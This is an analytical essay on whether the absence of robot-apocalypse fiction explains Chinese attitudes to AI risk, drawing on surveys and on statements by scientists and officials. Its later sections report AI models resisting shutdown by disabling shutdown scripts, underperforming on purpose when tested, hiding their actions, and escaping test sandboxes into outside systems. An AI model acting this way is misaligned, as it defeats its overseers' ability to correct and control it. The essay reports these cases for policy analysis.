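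The answers about catastrophe are mixed evidence for the absence claim. Chinese and German participants both thought it unlikely that AI would destroy humanity, but the Chinese rating was higher (−19.0 compared with −54.2), which a critic of the claim could cite. Chinese participants also thought it less unlikely that AI would see humans as a threat. But they thought it less likely than Germans did that humans would no longer be able to control AI (−37.0 compared with 0.0), which a defender could cite.

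The gaps between the two countries on destroying humanity (35 points) and on losing control (37 points) could be due to chance, because very few people rated each statement. The researchers collected a little over 1,200 ratings of each kind, or eight or nine per statement from each country. The answers varied so much that chance would be an unlikely explanation only for a gap of roughly 50 points or more on a single statement.

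One larger gap is in the personal risk from uncontrollable AI, which Germans rated at 70.4 and Chinese participants at 6.7. This gap would be hard to attribute to chance if it were the only comparison, but four ratings for each of 71 statements give 284 comparisons, and about 14 of them would look significant by chance even if the two countries did not differ. Some of the other answers are strange. For example, Germans rated AI that increases social justice (83.3) as far riskier than AI that destroys humanity (−20.8).

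Brauner and colleagues base their conclusions on the averages across all 71 statements and warn readers to treat the results for single statements with caution. The averages are more reliable, but they come from two circles of acquaintances, and a graduate student's friends and relatives are a poor guide to the views of China's 1.4 billion people.

The researchers also used a regression, a method for estimating how much each factor contributes to a result, to see how people weighed risk against benefit. On a scale from −1 to +1, it gave these equations:

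Germany: overall feeling = −0.103 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

China: overall feeling = 0.103 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

A statement people considered neither risky nor useful therefore got a slightly negative reaction in Germany and a slightly positive one in China. Perceived risk counted slightly more in Chinese reactions than in German ones, though the difference is only about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. We might expect risk to count less in China if participants there were calm because nobody had taught them to imagine the dangers of AI. Benefit and risk together explained less of the Chinese answers than of the German ones. The researchers suggest that trust in the Chinese government might account for some of the rest, but they did not measure that trust.

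### Countries that should look American, and one that should look Chinese

Comparing many countries is a better way than comparing two to test the claim that people in China fear AI less because they lack robot-apocalypse stories. If familiar stories about machine revolts make people fear AI, countries that watch a lot of Hollywood films should resemble the United States, however fast their economies are growing. Japan should resemble China, since people who make this argument about Asia usually cite Japan's friendly robots.

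| | Expected if stories decide | Survey result | Trust in own government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nervous | More nervous, less excited | 31% |
| Great Britain | Nervous | More nervous, less excited | 39% |
| Singapore | Nervous | More excited than nervous | 81% |
| Indonesia | Nervous | Among the most excited | 76% |
| Japan | Excited | Agrees with few statements about AI | 32% |
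| China | Excited | Among the most excited | No figure |

The English-speaking countries fit the prediction. Ipsos groups the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain together as more nervous about AI and less excited by it, and *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator* are well known in all four.

South-East Asia does not fit the idea that exposure to Hollywood makes people fear AI. In Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, people are more excited than nervous, and over 80 per cent expect AI to change their lives profoundly. Hollywood films play widely in all four countries, and Singapore's schools teach in English. An earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, summarised by Brauner and colleagues, found that worry dominated in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria. Nigeria's official language is English, so sharing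 a language with Hollywood is evidently not enough to make people anxious about AI.

Mexico is also hard to reconcile with the idea that American films make people fear AI, because it borders the United States and has easy access to those films. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60 per cent of Mexicans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67 per cent of Americans expected the opposite. The question was about jobs rather than killer robots, but much of the optimism that commentators cite in China is also about jobs.

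Nobody has measured how many robot-apocalypse stories people in Jakarta or Lagos have seen, which weakens the comparison. The absence claim has the same weakness, because its supporters have not measured how many such stories people in Chengdu have seen.

According to Stanford HAI, Japan consistently has some of the lowest rates of agreement with Ipsos's statements about AI, which cover understanding, trust, excitement and nervousness. Its people do not share China's enthusiasm. In a separate survey by Ipsos and Google, very few Japanese respondents were extremely excited about using AI for companionship, and 18 per cent said they did not know, the highest share of any country surveyed. Japanese people might have been expected to welcome AI companions more, because they grew up with the friendly robot in *Astroboy*.

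However, low agreement with every statement also means that few Japanese people said AI made them nervous. That could support the view that friendly robots reduce fear without necessarily creating excitement. Answering habits may also matter, because people in some countries are more reluctant to agree strongly with any statement. Japan is therefore strong evidence against the idea that gentle stories make people optimistic, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they keep people calm.

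Attitudes also change too quickly for literary traditions to explain. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year. The stories about machines in India and Germany cannot have changed that much in so short a time, although news and new products certainly did. An old tradition could still have shaped the attitudes a country started with.

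### Growth, trust and experience

Economic growth explains some of these differences better. China's income per head was only about $14,000 in 2025, less than a sixth of the American figure, but middle-aged entrepreneurs Xu met remembered eating meat once a year and earning $10 a month as graduates. People whose lives have improved that much alongside new technology have good reason to expect further improvement. Singapore is now richer than most of Europe and still optimistic, so optimism may depend on growth within living memory rather than current income. Japan, which has been rich for decades and has grown slowly since the early 1990s, also fits this explanation.

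Trust in government follows a similar pattern. Only 31 per cent of Americans and 32 per cent of Japanese people trusted their governments to regulate AI responsibly in 2025, compared with 70 per cent or more in all four South-East Asian countries. Several earlier studies cited by Brauner and colleagues found that people who trust their government more tend to view AI more favourably. But Stanford HAI's chart doesn't include China, where the explanation is most needed. Chinese answers would be hard to interpret anyway, because people may not feel free to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

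Trust does not fully explain attitudes to AI, since about 65 per cent of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI in the year their nervousness rose sharply. Trust may also result partly from optimism, because people who expect little harm from AI have less reason to doubt its regulators.

Experience with AI is a weaker explanation because cause and effect are hard to separate. Chinese employees use AI heavily and trust it, but they may use it because they already like it. Still, saving time with a chatbot gives people a reason to be excited about AI that has nothing to do with fiction. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done, compared with 56 per cent worldwide.

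Xu suggests another reason for the calm. She thinks China is about a year behind the United States in the technology and the hype, and that AGI does not feel imminent to most people there. If so, Chinese people may know what a robot apocalypse is but not expect one soon. She also found growing awareness that AI could affect jobs, though for many people this had not yet turned into fear. If she is right, worry in China should grow as AI improves, even without new stories about rebellious machines.

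These explanations overlap so much that a comparison of about 30 countries cannot separate them. In countries where incomes have risen fast, people often trust their government and are keen users of technology too. A 20-country study cited by Brauner and colleagues found that age, sex and education explained most of the variation in attitudes to AI, with men, younger people and the better educated more positive. If a survey reaches mainly young graduates in one country and a broader public in another, some of the difference between the two countries will therefore come from age and education rather than national culture.

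### How much fear a film would have to cause

None of Ipsos's eleven statements about AI covers which films people have seen, but a rough calculation shows how large an effect the films would need to have to explain the whole gap in excitement between Chinese people and Americans. In the CBS News survey, 81 per cent of Americans had seen at least one of the AI films listed. The assumption most favourable to the absence claim is that nobody in China had seen any. Americans who had seen none would then be as excited as Chinese people, at 84 per cent, and watching the films would have to reduce that share by 57 points, to 27 per cent.

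If 30 per cent of people in China had seen such a film, seeing one would have to lower the share of viewers who are excited by 90 percentage points, and 111 per cent of the people who had seen none would have to be excited, which is impossible. The explanation cannot hold if more than about 21 per cent of Chinese people have seen such a film. Judging by cinema ticket sales, up to 14 per cent may already have seen at least one of the two *Wandering Earth* films.

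This calculation assumes that a film has the same effect in both countries. If Chinese viewers discount foreign dangers, the difference comes from how they interpret the story rather than from the absence of such stories.

The calculation also covers only the direct effect of watching. Many people who have never seen *The Terminator* know what Skynet is, and journalists illustrate articles about AI with the film's red-eyed robots. A defender could argue that the films create a general climate of fear that affects viewers and non-viewers. This is possible, but a claim about a whole culture, including its newspapers, is much harder to test than one about what people have watched. Research cited by Brauner and colleagues has found that Chinese media present AI as innovative and promising, while German media are more cautious about privacy and fakes, and a climate of that kind could exist without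 any fiction.

A survey in China by Di Cui and Fang Wu (2019) comes closer to testing this. According to a summary by Brauner and colleagues, people who used media more often also saw more benefits in AI, but media use was not linked to how much risk they saw. The link with benefits was weaker among people for whom AI was personally relevant. The likely explanation is that state-controlled media portray AI favourably. Cui and Wu studied media use in general, not fiction, and optimistic people may follow the news more. Still, the results better fit the view that Chinese media encourage hope about AI than the view that they remove fear of it.

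A British survey by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal (2019) suggests that stories alone do not determine people's reactions. They identified eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. According to Brauner and colleagues, people's sense of the benefits outweighed their concern for only two of the eight, so at least two of the hopeful narratives left people more concerned than pleased. Many participants felt powerless against the governments and companies developing AI, and distrust of those institutions may have made even hopeful stories sound threatening.

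### What an experiment would need

None of these surveys can show that a story caused anyone's fear, because anxious people may choose frightening stories. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning some people to watch a film about a machine revolt and others to watch something else. If the groups are large, any lasting difference between them must come from the films.

The groups need to be large to detect a small effect. If 40 per cent of people are nervous about AI without seeing the film and 45 per cent after seeing it, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 20 points, they would need fewer than 100 in each. If Brauner and colleagues had divided their 112 participants into two equal groups and shown one of them a film, they could have reliably detected only an effect of about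 26 points or more.

A war or disaster film would be a fairer choice for the comparison group than a gentle comedy. If that group watches a comedy, the machine-revolt group may be more nervous simply because it has just watched people die. Researchers should also ask the same questions again some weeks later, because the absence claim is about lasting attitudes and a fright may wear off by the next morning.

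It is easier to survey an audience before and after an event, as organisers did at the Harvard event on extinction risk. But people who attend such an event have chosen to hear about the subject, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of any change the event caused. A talk about real risks also differs from a story because the speaker is asking the audience to believe it.

Results from American volunteers would not transfer easily to China. Most Americans already know the plot of *The Terminator*, so watching it again might have little effect on them, even if the first viewing had frightened them for years. The effect could be larger among people who had never encountered such a story, which the absence claim implies is true of the Chinese public.

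*The Wandering Earth II* would suit a Chinese experiment unusually well because it reveals MOSS's plan only in a scene during the credits. Researchers could show everyone the film but only half of them that scene. Both groups would see the same disasters and heroic astronauts, so any difference in their fear of AI would come from the machine's revolt. However, it would be hard to find enough people in China who had not already seen the ending.

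## What Chinese officials, scientists and executives say about AI risk

People who think China has no robot-apocalypse stories may conclude that Beijing will never take the danger of AI seriously. In June 2025 the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in Washington that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks of AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that translates the remarks of three leading researchers, quotes him as an example of a common mistake. Mahnken's remark was not about fiction, but anyone who thinks China has no such stories will find it easy to believe.

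### From stories to decisions

Popular stories would have to influence a government decision in three steps. They have to shape the public, or the future elite while they are young. That influence then has to affect how officials, leading scientists and company heads judge danger, and their judgement has to affect policy. If each step had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be about 34 per cent.

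The argument that Chinese leaders are less cautious about AI because China has no robot-apocalypse stories also depends on those leaders having no other source of caution, such as a laboratory report or a bad accident.

The case that fiction influences Chinese officials through public opinion is weak, because surveys give little sign that stories decide how much people fear AI, and because the state does a great deal to shape public opinion. According to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), posts about self-driving car crashes have attracted wide attention online and then been censored. State media have compared taxi drivers' worries about their jobs to the Luddite movement, and China allows no independent trade unions, which have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Public worry does reach officials, but it is worry about jobs, and in January the government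 promised a plan to deal with AI's effect on employment.

The influence of the stories Chinese leaders grew up with is easier to check. Xi Jinping turned ten in 1963, the year of Xiao Jianheng's story about a robot dog that leads lost children home. Leaders of his age grew up when editors wanted helpful robots and Mao had ruled that machines could not think. If childhood stories decided how people judge AI, this generation should be among the least worried in the world. Yet Xi told a meeting of Party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", and government bodies under him have published warnings about machines competing with humans for power.

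Xi might worry even more about AI if he had grown up with *The Terminator*. But a defender of the claim who argues this is no longer explaining an absence of concern, only a difference in its amount, which nobody has measured.

### Three scientists in their own words

Logogram calls it "quite silly" to assume that China has no conversation about AI risk. It says Chinese researchers "have read the sci-fi, have heard the pronouncements of doom", and that many of the younger ones follow the debate on foreign platforms. The essay does not list what they have read, so this is an informed observer's impression, but the three scientists' statements support the broader claim that people in China discuss AI risk.

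Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain" that could match or surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one, because engineers could copy the brain's functions with faster parts. The superbrain could then run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. He hoped that it would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity would merge into a grander stage of evolution, but he added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen."

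His 2015 article appeared a year before AlphaGo's victory, which Liu Weijia credits with making people take worries about AI seriously. In 2021 Huang and six colleagues wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of AGI. They named three sources of danger: people cannot interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and the machine's consciousness may be uncontrollable. Logogram finds the paper muddled. Huang's team recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then shortly afterwards says this would be extremely difficult.

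Huang later distinguished sudden dangers, like the atomic bomb, from slow ones, like pollution from chemical fertiliser. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. His case shows why worry and policy should be assessed separately. He has thought about superhuman machines for over a decade, but his concern has had little visible effect on his laboratory, which has not produced much research on AI safety.

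Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate. The name refers to the 45-degree line that equal progress would make on a graph of safety against capability. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the law expresses a priority, and a laboratory cannot use it to judge when it has done enough.

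Zhou and his colleagues also proposed a ladder of safety methods. On the lowest rung, training gives a system roughly the right values. On the middle rung, people can intervene in its workings. On the top rung, the system reflects on its own values and the likely consequences of its actions. Logogram objects that some of these methods, such as understanding a large model's internal mechanisms, are still research goals.

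The third scientist, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, helped found China's AI research in the 1970s. At a conference in 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He meant that neural networks behave in ways their makers cannot reliably predict or direct. Zhang evidently knows the popular story of the intelligent machine that escapes its makers.

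Zhang also takes the more distant danger seriously. "If the intelligence of machines surpasses ours, we will lose control over them," he has said, and he wants regulators to restrict such machines. But he thinks no regulation will remove the tension between restricting an intelligent machine and giving it the freedom and initiative it needs. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress these problems.

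Fiction may have influenced the vocabulary of AI risk in China. Huang's paper gives uncontrollable consciousness as the cause, Zhang warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and the government's first safety framework includes the term "self-awareness". Machines become conscious in much the same way in "Siema", *The Terminator* and *The Wandering Earth II*. But Logogram suggests that Zhang's term stands for a combination of long-term goals, awareness of one's situation and strategic planning, which would make it a loose name for something engineers can study. The vocabulary may also have come from Chinese philosophers, who had been arguing about machine consciousness since the 1960s.

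Three scientists cannot represent a profession, and Logogram chose them partly because they are among the most outspoken on safety. A better test would be to ask a random sample of AI researchers in both countries how likely they think human extinction is, and then which machine-revolt stories they knew before they entered the field. The three do prove Mahnken's suspicion wrong. Most of their remarks come from Chinese-language publications or speeches to Chinese audiences, so the scientists were not performing for foreigners. Logogram concedes that some Chinese experts may be trying to look like farsighted members of a global elite, but that would hardly explain an article from 2015.

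Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes other Chinese academics and engineers who doubt that AI will rescue the economy and think that relying on it too heavily could worsen structural problems. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that over the previous two years, China's AI community had significantly changed how it discussed safety. ChatGPT came out at the start of that period and *The Wandering Earth II* followed within two months, so the timing alone cannot show which influenced the discussion more. The scientists' remarks are about neural networks, sensors and language models, which suggests that ChatGPT had more influence than the film.

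### Three versions of a safety framework

The clearest official statements come from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It has published three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies risks and recommends ways to reduce them.

| Version | Published | What it added on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
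| 1.0 | September 2024 | Future AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0 | September 2025 | Intelligence may leap suddenly; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 3.0 | September 2026 | AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress; some models have resisted shutdown |

TC260 released the first version on 9 September 2024, together with an English text that SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces. According to the framework, as translated in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), future AI may "independently acquire external resources, reproduce itself, generate self-awareness, and seek external power". This is much like what MOSS does in *The Wandering Earth II*. But AI safety researchers had also been writing for years about systems that gather resources and copy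 themselves to protect their goals, so the resemblance does not show that the committee got the idea from the film.

The second version warned of sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, China Daily (2025) reported. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) took the second version as evidence of growing concern about losing control of AI.

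The committee TC260 wrote in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) that AI was already showing a tendency to learn, optimise and improve itself at an accelerating rate. It called for attention and vigilance over whether this would outrun human foresight and control. The framework's principles include quick action against risks to human survival and research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. They also make promoting AI innovation the first priority.

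The most revealing passage is a box about unexpected behaviour. TC260 cited industry reports of models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, having changed or disabled the shutdown script. Other models in the reports detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. This last case sounds like the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models.

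The committee took its example of a machine disabling its own off switch from news about the industry, though it would fit easily into a film. This is direct evidence of where one influential group of Chinese officials and experts gets its picture of AI risk, and it shows how someone can learn about rebellious machines without reading a novel. The models in the box may not have been rebelling in the full sense, since they were trying to finish a task or score well. They resemble the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps carrying out its order, except that they also acted to avoid being stopped.

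The frameworks list loss of control among many other risks, including biased algorithms, poisoned data and robots that injure people, so they do not prove that it is high on Beijing's agenda. Even the third version is not mandatory, although in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) the law scholar Wen Yuheng says he expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On"), a report by the state broadcaster CNR for a domestic audience, discusses testing, supply chains and the duties of companies but does not mention that AI might escape control.

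Chinese law doesn't require companies to test for catastrophic risks either, such as a model helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon, Lily Kuo of The New York Times reported in September 2026. Regulators have done more about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under guidelines issued in May, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision, according to The Straits Times. The guidelines also mention "operational loss of control", which is far less serious than the end of humanity but calls for some of the same precautions.

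### Worry and rhetoric

In September 2026 AI safety became part of a quarrel between China and the United States. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide, with China's cooperation. The Chinese government dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering". The next day the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI.

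According to Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, Chen ranked threats to social stability first, namely deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" (attempts to manipulate what a population believes). He ranked cyber threats second and did not include human extinction. Chen also wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and that no single country should monopolise AI.

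Chen's omission of extinction is not strong evidence that Beijing is unconcerned about it. His ministry hunts spies and protects the Party's rule, so he would naturally rank threats to the state first, and an American intelligence chief might well produce a similar list. TC260 published its third framework, which refers to human survival, one day after Chen's essay. Commentators who quote only one of the two will conclude that Beijing ignores the danger or that it shares Silicon Valley's fears, depending on which they choose.

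Each document also contains complaints about the United States. In the framework, TC260 listed export controls by "individual countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain. It criticised closed models, the kind that leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms. But it also criticised open models, the speciality of Chinese companies, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. This suggests that the officials were not trying only to criticise Washington.

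The date of a statement helps to separate worry from rhetoric. The committee first warned about machines seeking power in 2024, two years before Amodei's proposal, so it cannot have been answering him. Some of the scepticism also predates the quarrel. In January 2026, an article on a China Daily website argued that language models simply learn which words tend to follow others, and that AI "doomers" misunderstand them (China Daily 2026). The uncle in Xiao's 1963 story reached much the same conclusion, insisting that machines are still machines, but he argued from Marxism rather than statistics.

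Another test is whether the speaker gives anything up by making a statement. Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and he repeated the point to President Trump in September. He gave up very little by saying so, since no government would argue for the opposite. A rule that delayed a profitable Chinese model until it had passed a test for dangerous abilities would be a stronger sign of worry, and China has not adopted one for catastrophic risks. Statements like Xi's may be sincere, but they cannot show how much a government would give up for safety.

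Xi's phrase is also ambiguous, because the humans in control might be the user, the developer or the Communist Party. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces Chinese AI policy partly to the Party's idea of "managing society", in which society is naturally unstable and needs constant regulation to prevent chaos. A leader who thinks this way can dislike the idea of something powerful and unsupervised without the influence of robot stories. He may also be satisfied with an AI that obeys the Party completely, which many people elsewhere would find frightening.

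Chinese newspapers have reported warnings of a robot apocalypse while also casting suspicion on the people who make them. On 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times article headlined "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'", which relayed the fears of three Anthropic employees that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. David Cowhig translated the article in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Global Times also attacked Anthropic's call to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic.

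### Executives and the dark forest

Some executives say that Chinese AI isn't yet good enough to be frightening. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether it had reached the level at which companies face the risks Americans were debating. Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", he said. Thorbecke thinks this is the wrong lesson. Eric Xu's explanation of Chinese calm resembles Selina Xu's. If both are right, Chinese executives should become more worried as their models improve.

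In August the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got out of a restricted environment during a security test. A recent paper whose authors include Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". The warning is about an engineering problem rather than a future catastrophe, but DeepSeek also says its goal is AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), believes that Chinese laboratories take AGI more seriously than most outsiders realise. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of safety to American companies and borrow the solutions. A company with this strategy could believe that AI is dangerous and still spend little on safety.

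In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies signed a pledge on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "strong similarity" between the pledge and international thinking about catastrophic risk. China Media Project calls this an "imagined convergence". They disagree partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An executive who promises *anquan* may be promising to keep AI from going rogue, to keep hackers out, or to stop a chatbot from saying anything politically forbidden. Companies' publications are a better guide than their pledges. Kuo's report cites figures from the safety organisation Concordia AI showing that only five of the ten leading Chinese AI companies released safety test results between June 2025 and May 2026.

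Chinese executives use Liu Cixin's dark forest mainly to talk about one another. The New Yorker's 2019 profile of Liu noted that Chinese technology entrepreneurs discuss the trilogy as a metaphor for cut-throat competition between companies. The metaphor fits a market where larger rivals can copy or crush a start-up as soon as they notice it. Readers who apply the story to politics, as on Zhihu, usually have the United States in mind. Both groups use it to describe threats from other people. When Huang, Zhou and Zhang discuss machines that might escape control, they don't use Liu's terms.

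The dark forest describes one part of the AI debate rather well, namely how Beijing interprets American warnings. As in Liu's chain of suspicion, Beijing cannot infer the motive from the message, because an American company would ask China to slow down whether it sincerely feared AI or wanted to protect its lead. Amodei made the motive harder to judge by arguing in the Financial Times that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states while they slow down, and should not sell China powerful chips. Sarah Sun, who founded a Chinese AI safety community in Shanghai, told Kuo that such arguments make the warnings look like a pretext for containing China.

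Fast and frequent communication is one of the conditions under which Ou's model of the dark forest allows peace. Unlike civilisations separated by light years, the Chinese and American governments can talk to each other, and at their September summit Xi and Trump agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. But Thorbecke points out that Beijing declined an American call on a crisis line when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. She would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly, before anything goes wrong.

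### Rival explanations for official calm

Kuo's report, also published in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), offers two explanations that do not depend on fiction. One is confidence in the state. She writes that if an AI went rogue, Beijing could "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". The government has brought the internet under control, and during the pandemic it locked down whole cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people. The technology writer Afra Wang asked Kuo how anyone could persuade a Party with such power over the physical world to fear something inside a computer.

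It is plausible that many officials feel this way, but the argument is less convincing as a reason to feel safe. Pulling the plug works on a system in one known building, but not on copies that have spread to computers in other countries. It also does more harm as hospitals, power grids and payments come to depend on AI. In Liu Cixin's *China 2185*, this response kills many people. And if a model hides what it is doing, as some of those in TC260's examples did, officials may not know that they need to shut it down.

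Kuo's other explanation is suspicion of American motives. Chinese media accuse American companies of "fear marketing", or advertising how powerful a product is by warning how dangerous it could be. Zhou's *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (2026) treats the whole American debate as a contest over who defines safety and writes the industry's rules. Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia told The News International (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

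Suspicion explains the response to Amodei well, but it does not explain what officials think about AI itself. A warning can be self-serving and true, and a minister could reject an American proposal in public while funding research on the same danger at home. Suspicion also cannot explain why people in the Chinese industry were calm before the American warnings became so prominent. Jie Cai, whom Mamaev (2026), in *NYT*, identifies as a former AI safety researcher at Tsinghua, told Kuo that most people in the Chinese industry take no notice of the warnings. This differs from distrust, because people have to listen to a warning before they can decide it is a trick.

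Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that can improve a huge number of industries, and that the main policy of recent years is therefore called "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus science. Under this plan, the government wants AI to reach more than 70 per cent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In the United States, people fit every new development into a story about the approach of AGI, whereas Chinese leaders, Sheehan says, look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind".

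Sheehan argues that the same event means different things to people with different expectations, without saying that the Americans are wrong. When an agent breaks out of a test environment, an American who has been waiting for AGI may see the beginning of the end, while a Chinese official may see a security fault in a useful product. This account fits the frameworks better than the claim that China has no robot-apocalypse stories, because it predicts that officials will notice such incidents and list them alongside poisoned data and faulty robots, as TC260 did. It fits the preface to the third version less well, because the worry about self-acceleration there is broader than any single product.

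A related explanation is that people who expect AGI to arrive slowly have less reason to panic, because there would be time to correct mistakes. In an essay quoted by Thompson, Qian writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to grow gradually out of robots learning in the physical world, whereas Americans imagine software rapidly improving itself. She connects this difference to China's strength in robotics and its shortage of advanced chips. But the second framework's mention of sudden leaps and Huang's self-improving superbrain show that some people in China expect the faster scenario too.

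These explanations are compatible, and together they account for most of what officials and executives have said without reference to fiction. A lack of robot-apocalypse stories could still be one influence among many. To show this, supporters of the claim would need an example that it explains better than the other explanations do, such as two officials with similar jobs and information who judge AI differently because only one of them grew up with machine-revolt stories.

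### Did science fiction shape the Western builders?

Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson that the people building AI in the United States, and in the West generally, "have been deeply shaped by the science fiction stories" of their youth. He means hopeful stories, such as *The Player of Games* (1988) by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, which takes place in a rich and peaceful civilisation run largely by benevolent machines. On this view, fiction has had an unusual influence on Californian engineers, who believe they are building the future they read about, and Chinese calm needs no special explanation.

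Schneider calls this a "hot take", but some circumstantial evidence supports it. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, named two of SpaceX's landing ships after spaceships in *The Player of Games*. He evidently likes the book, but it may not have influenced his plans. Frant Gwo has said that *Terminator 2* made him want to direct science fiction, which is better evidence of influence because he connects a particular film to a particular decision.

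To support Schneider's claim, a researcher would need a comparison group. Suppose 60 per cent of the founders of AI companies read Banks when they were young. If 60 per cent of the founders of other software companies did too, the novels cannot explain why some founders chose AI. If only 20 per cent of them did, the novels might explain the difference, though an early fascination with intelligent machines could have led people to both the books and the career. Letters, diaries or applications written before the founders became famous would be more reliable than interviews now, because successful people like to tell neat stories about their childhoods.

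Another difficulty for the claim is that the same people talk about AI in very different ways. Jan Krikke blames science fiction for Western dread of AGI, while Schneider credits it with Western ambition. Amodei runs a company that is trying to build extremely powerful AI, and he also warns that the technology may escape control. Perhaps he and others like him absorbed both kinds of story. But if fiction can explain hope, fear and any mixture of the two, it is of little use for predicting what a particular builder will believe or do.

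The hopeful vision also appears in China. Huang has said that the "core mission" of AGI is to guard human civilisation and expand it into space, and he hopes AI will free people from the limits of their bodies. Liu Cixin says much the same about AI and the wider universe. If Chinese builders share such hopes, Schneider's contrast between the two countries depends on where Huang and his colleagues got theirs. They could have come from Chinese novels, translated Western ones or the technical papers that Huang was reading in 2015. Huang ends his article with a sentence by the British computing pioneer Alan Turing, which he translated into classical Chinese.
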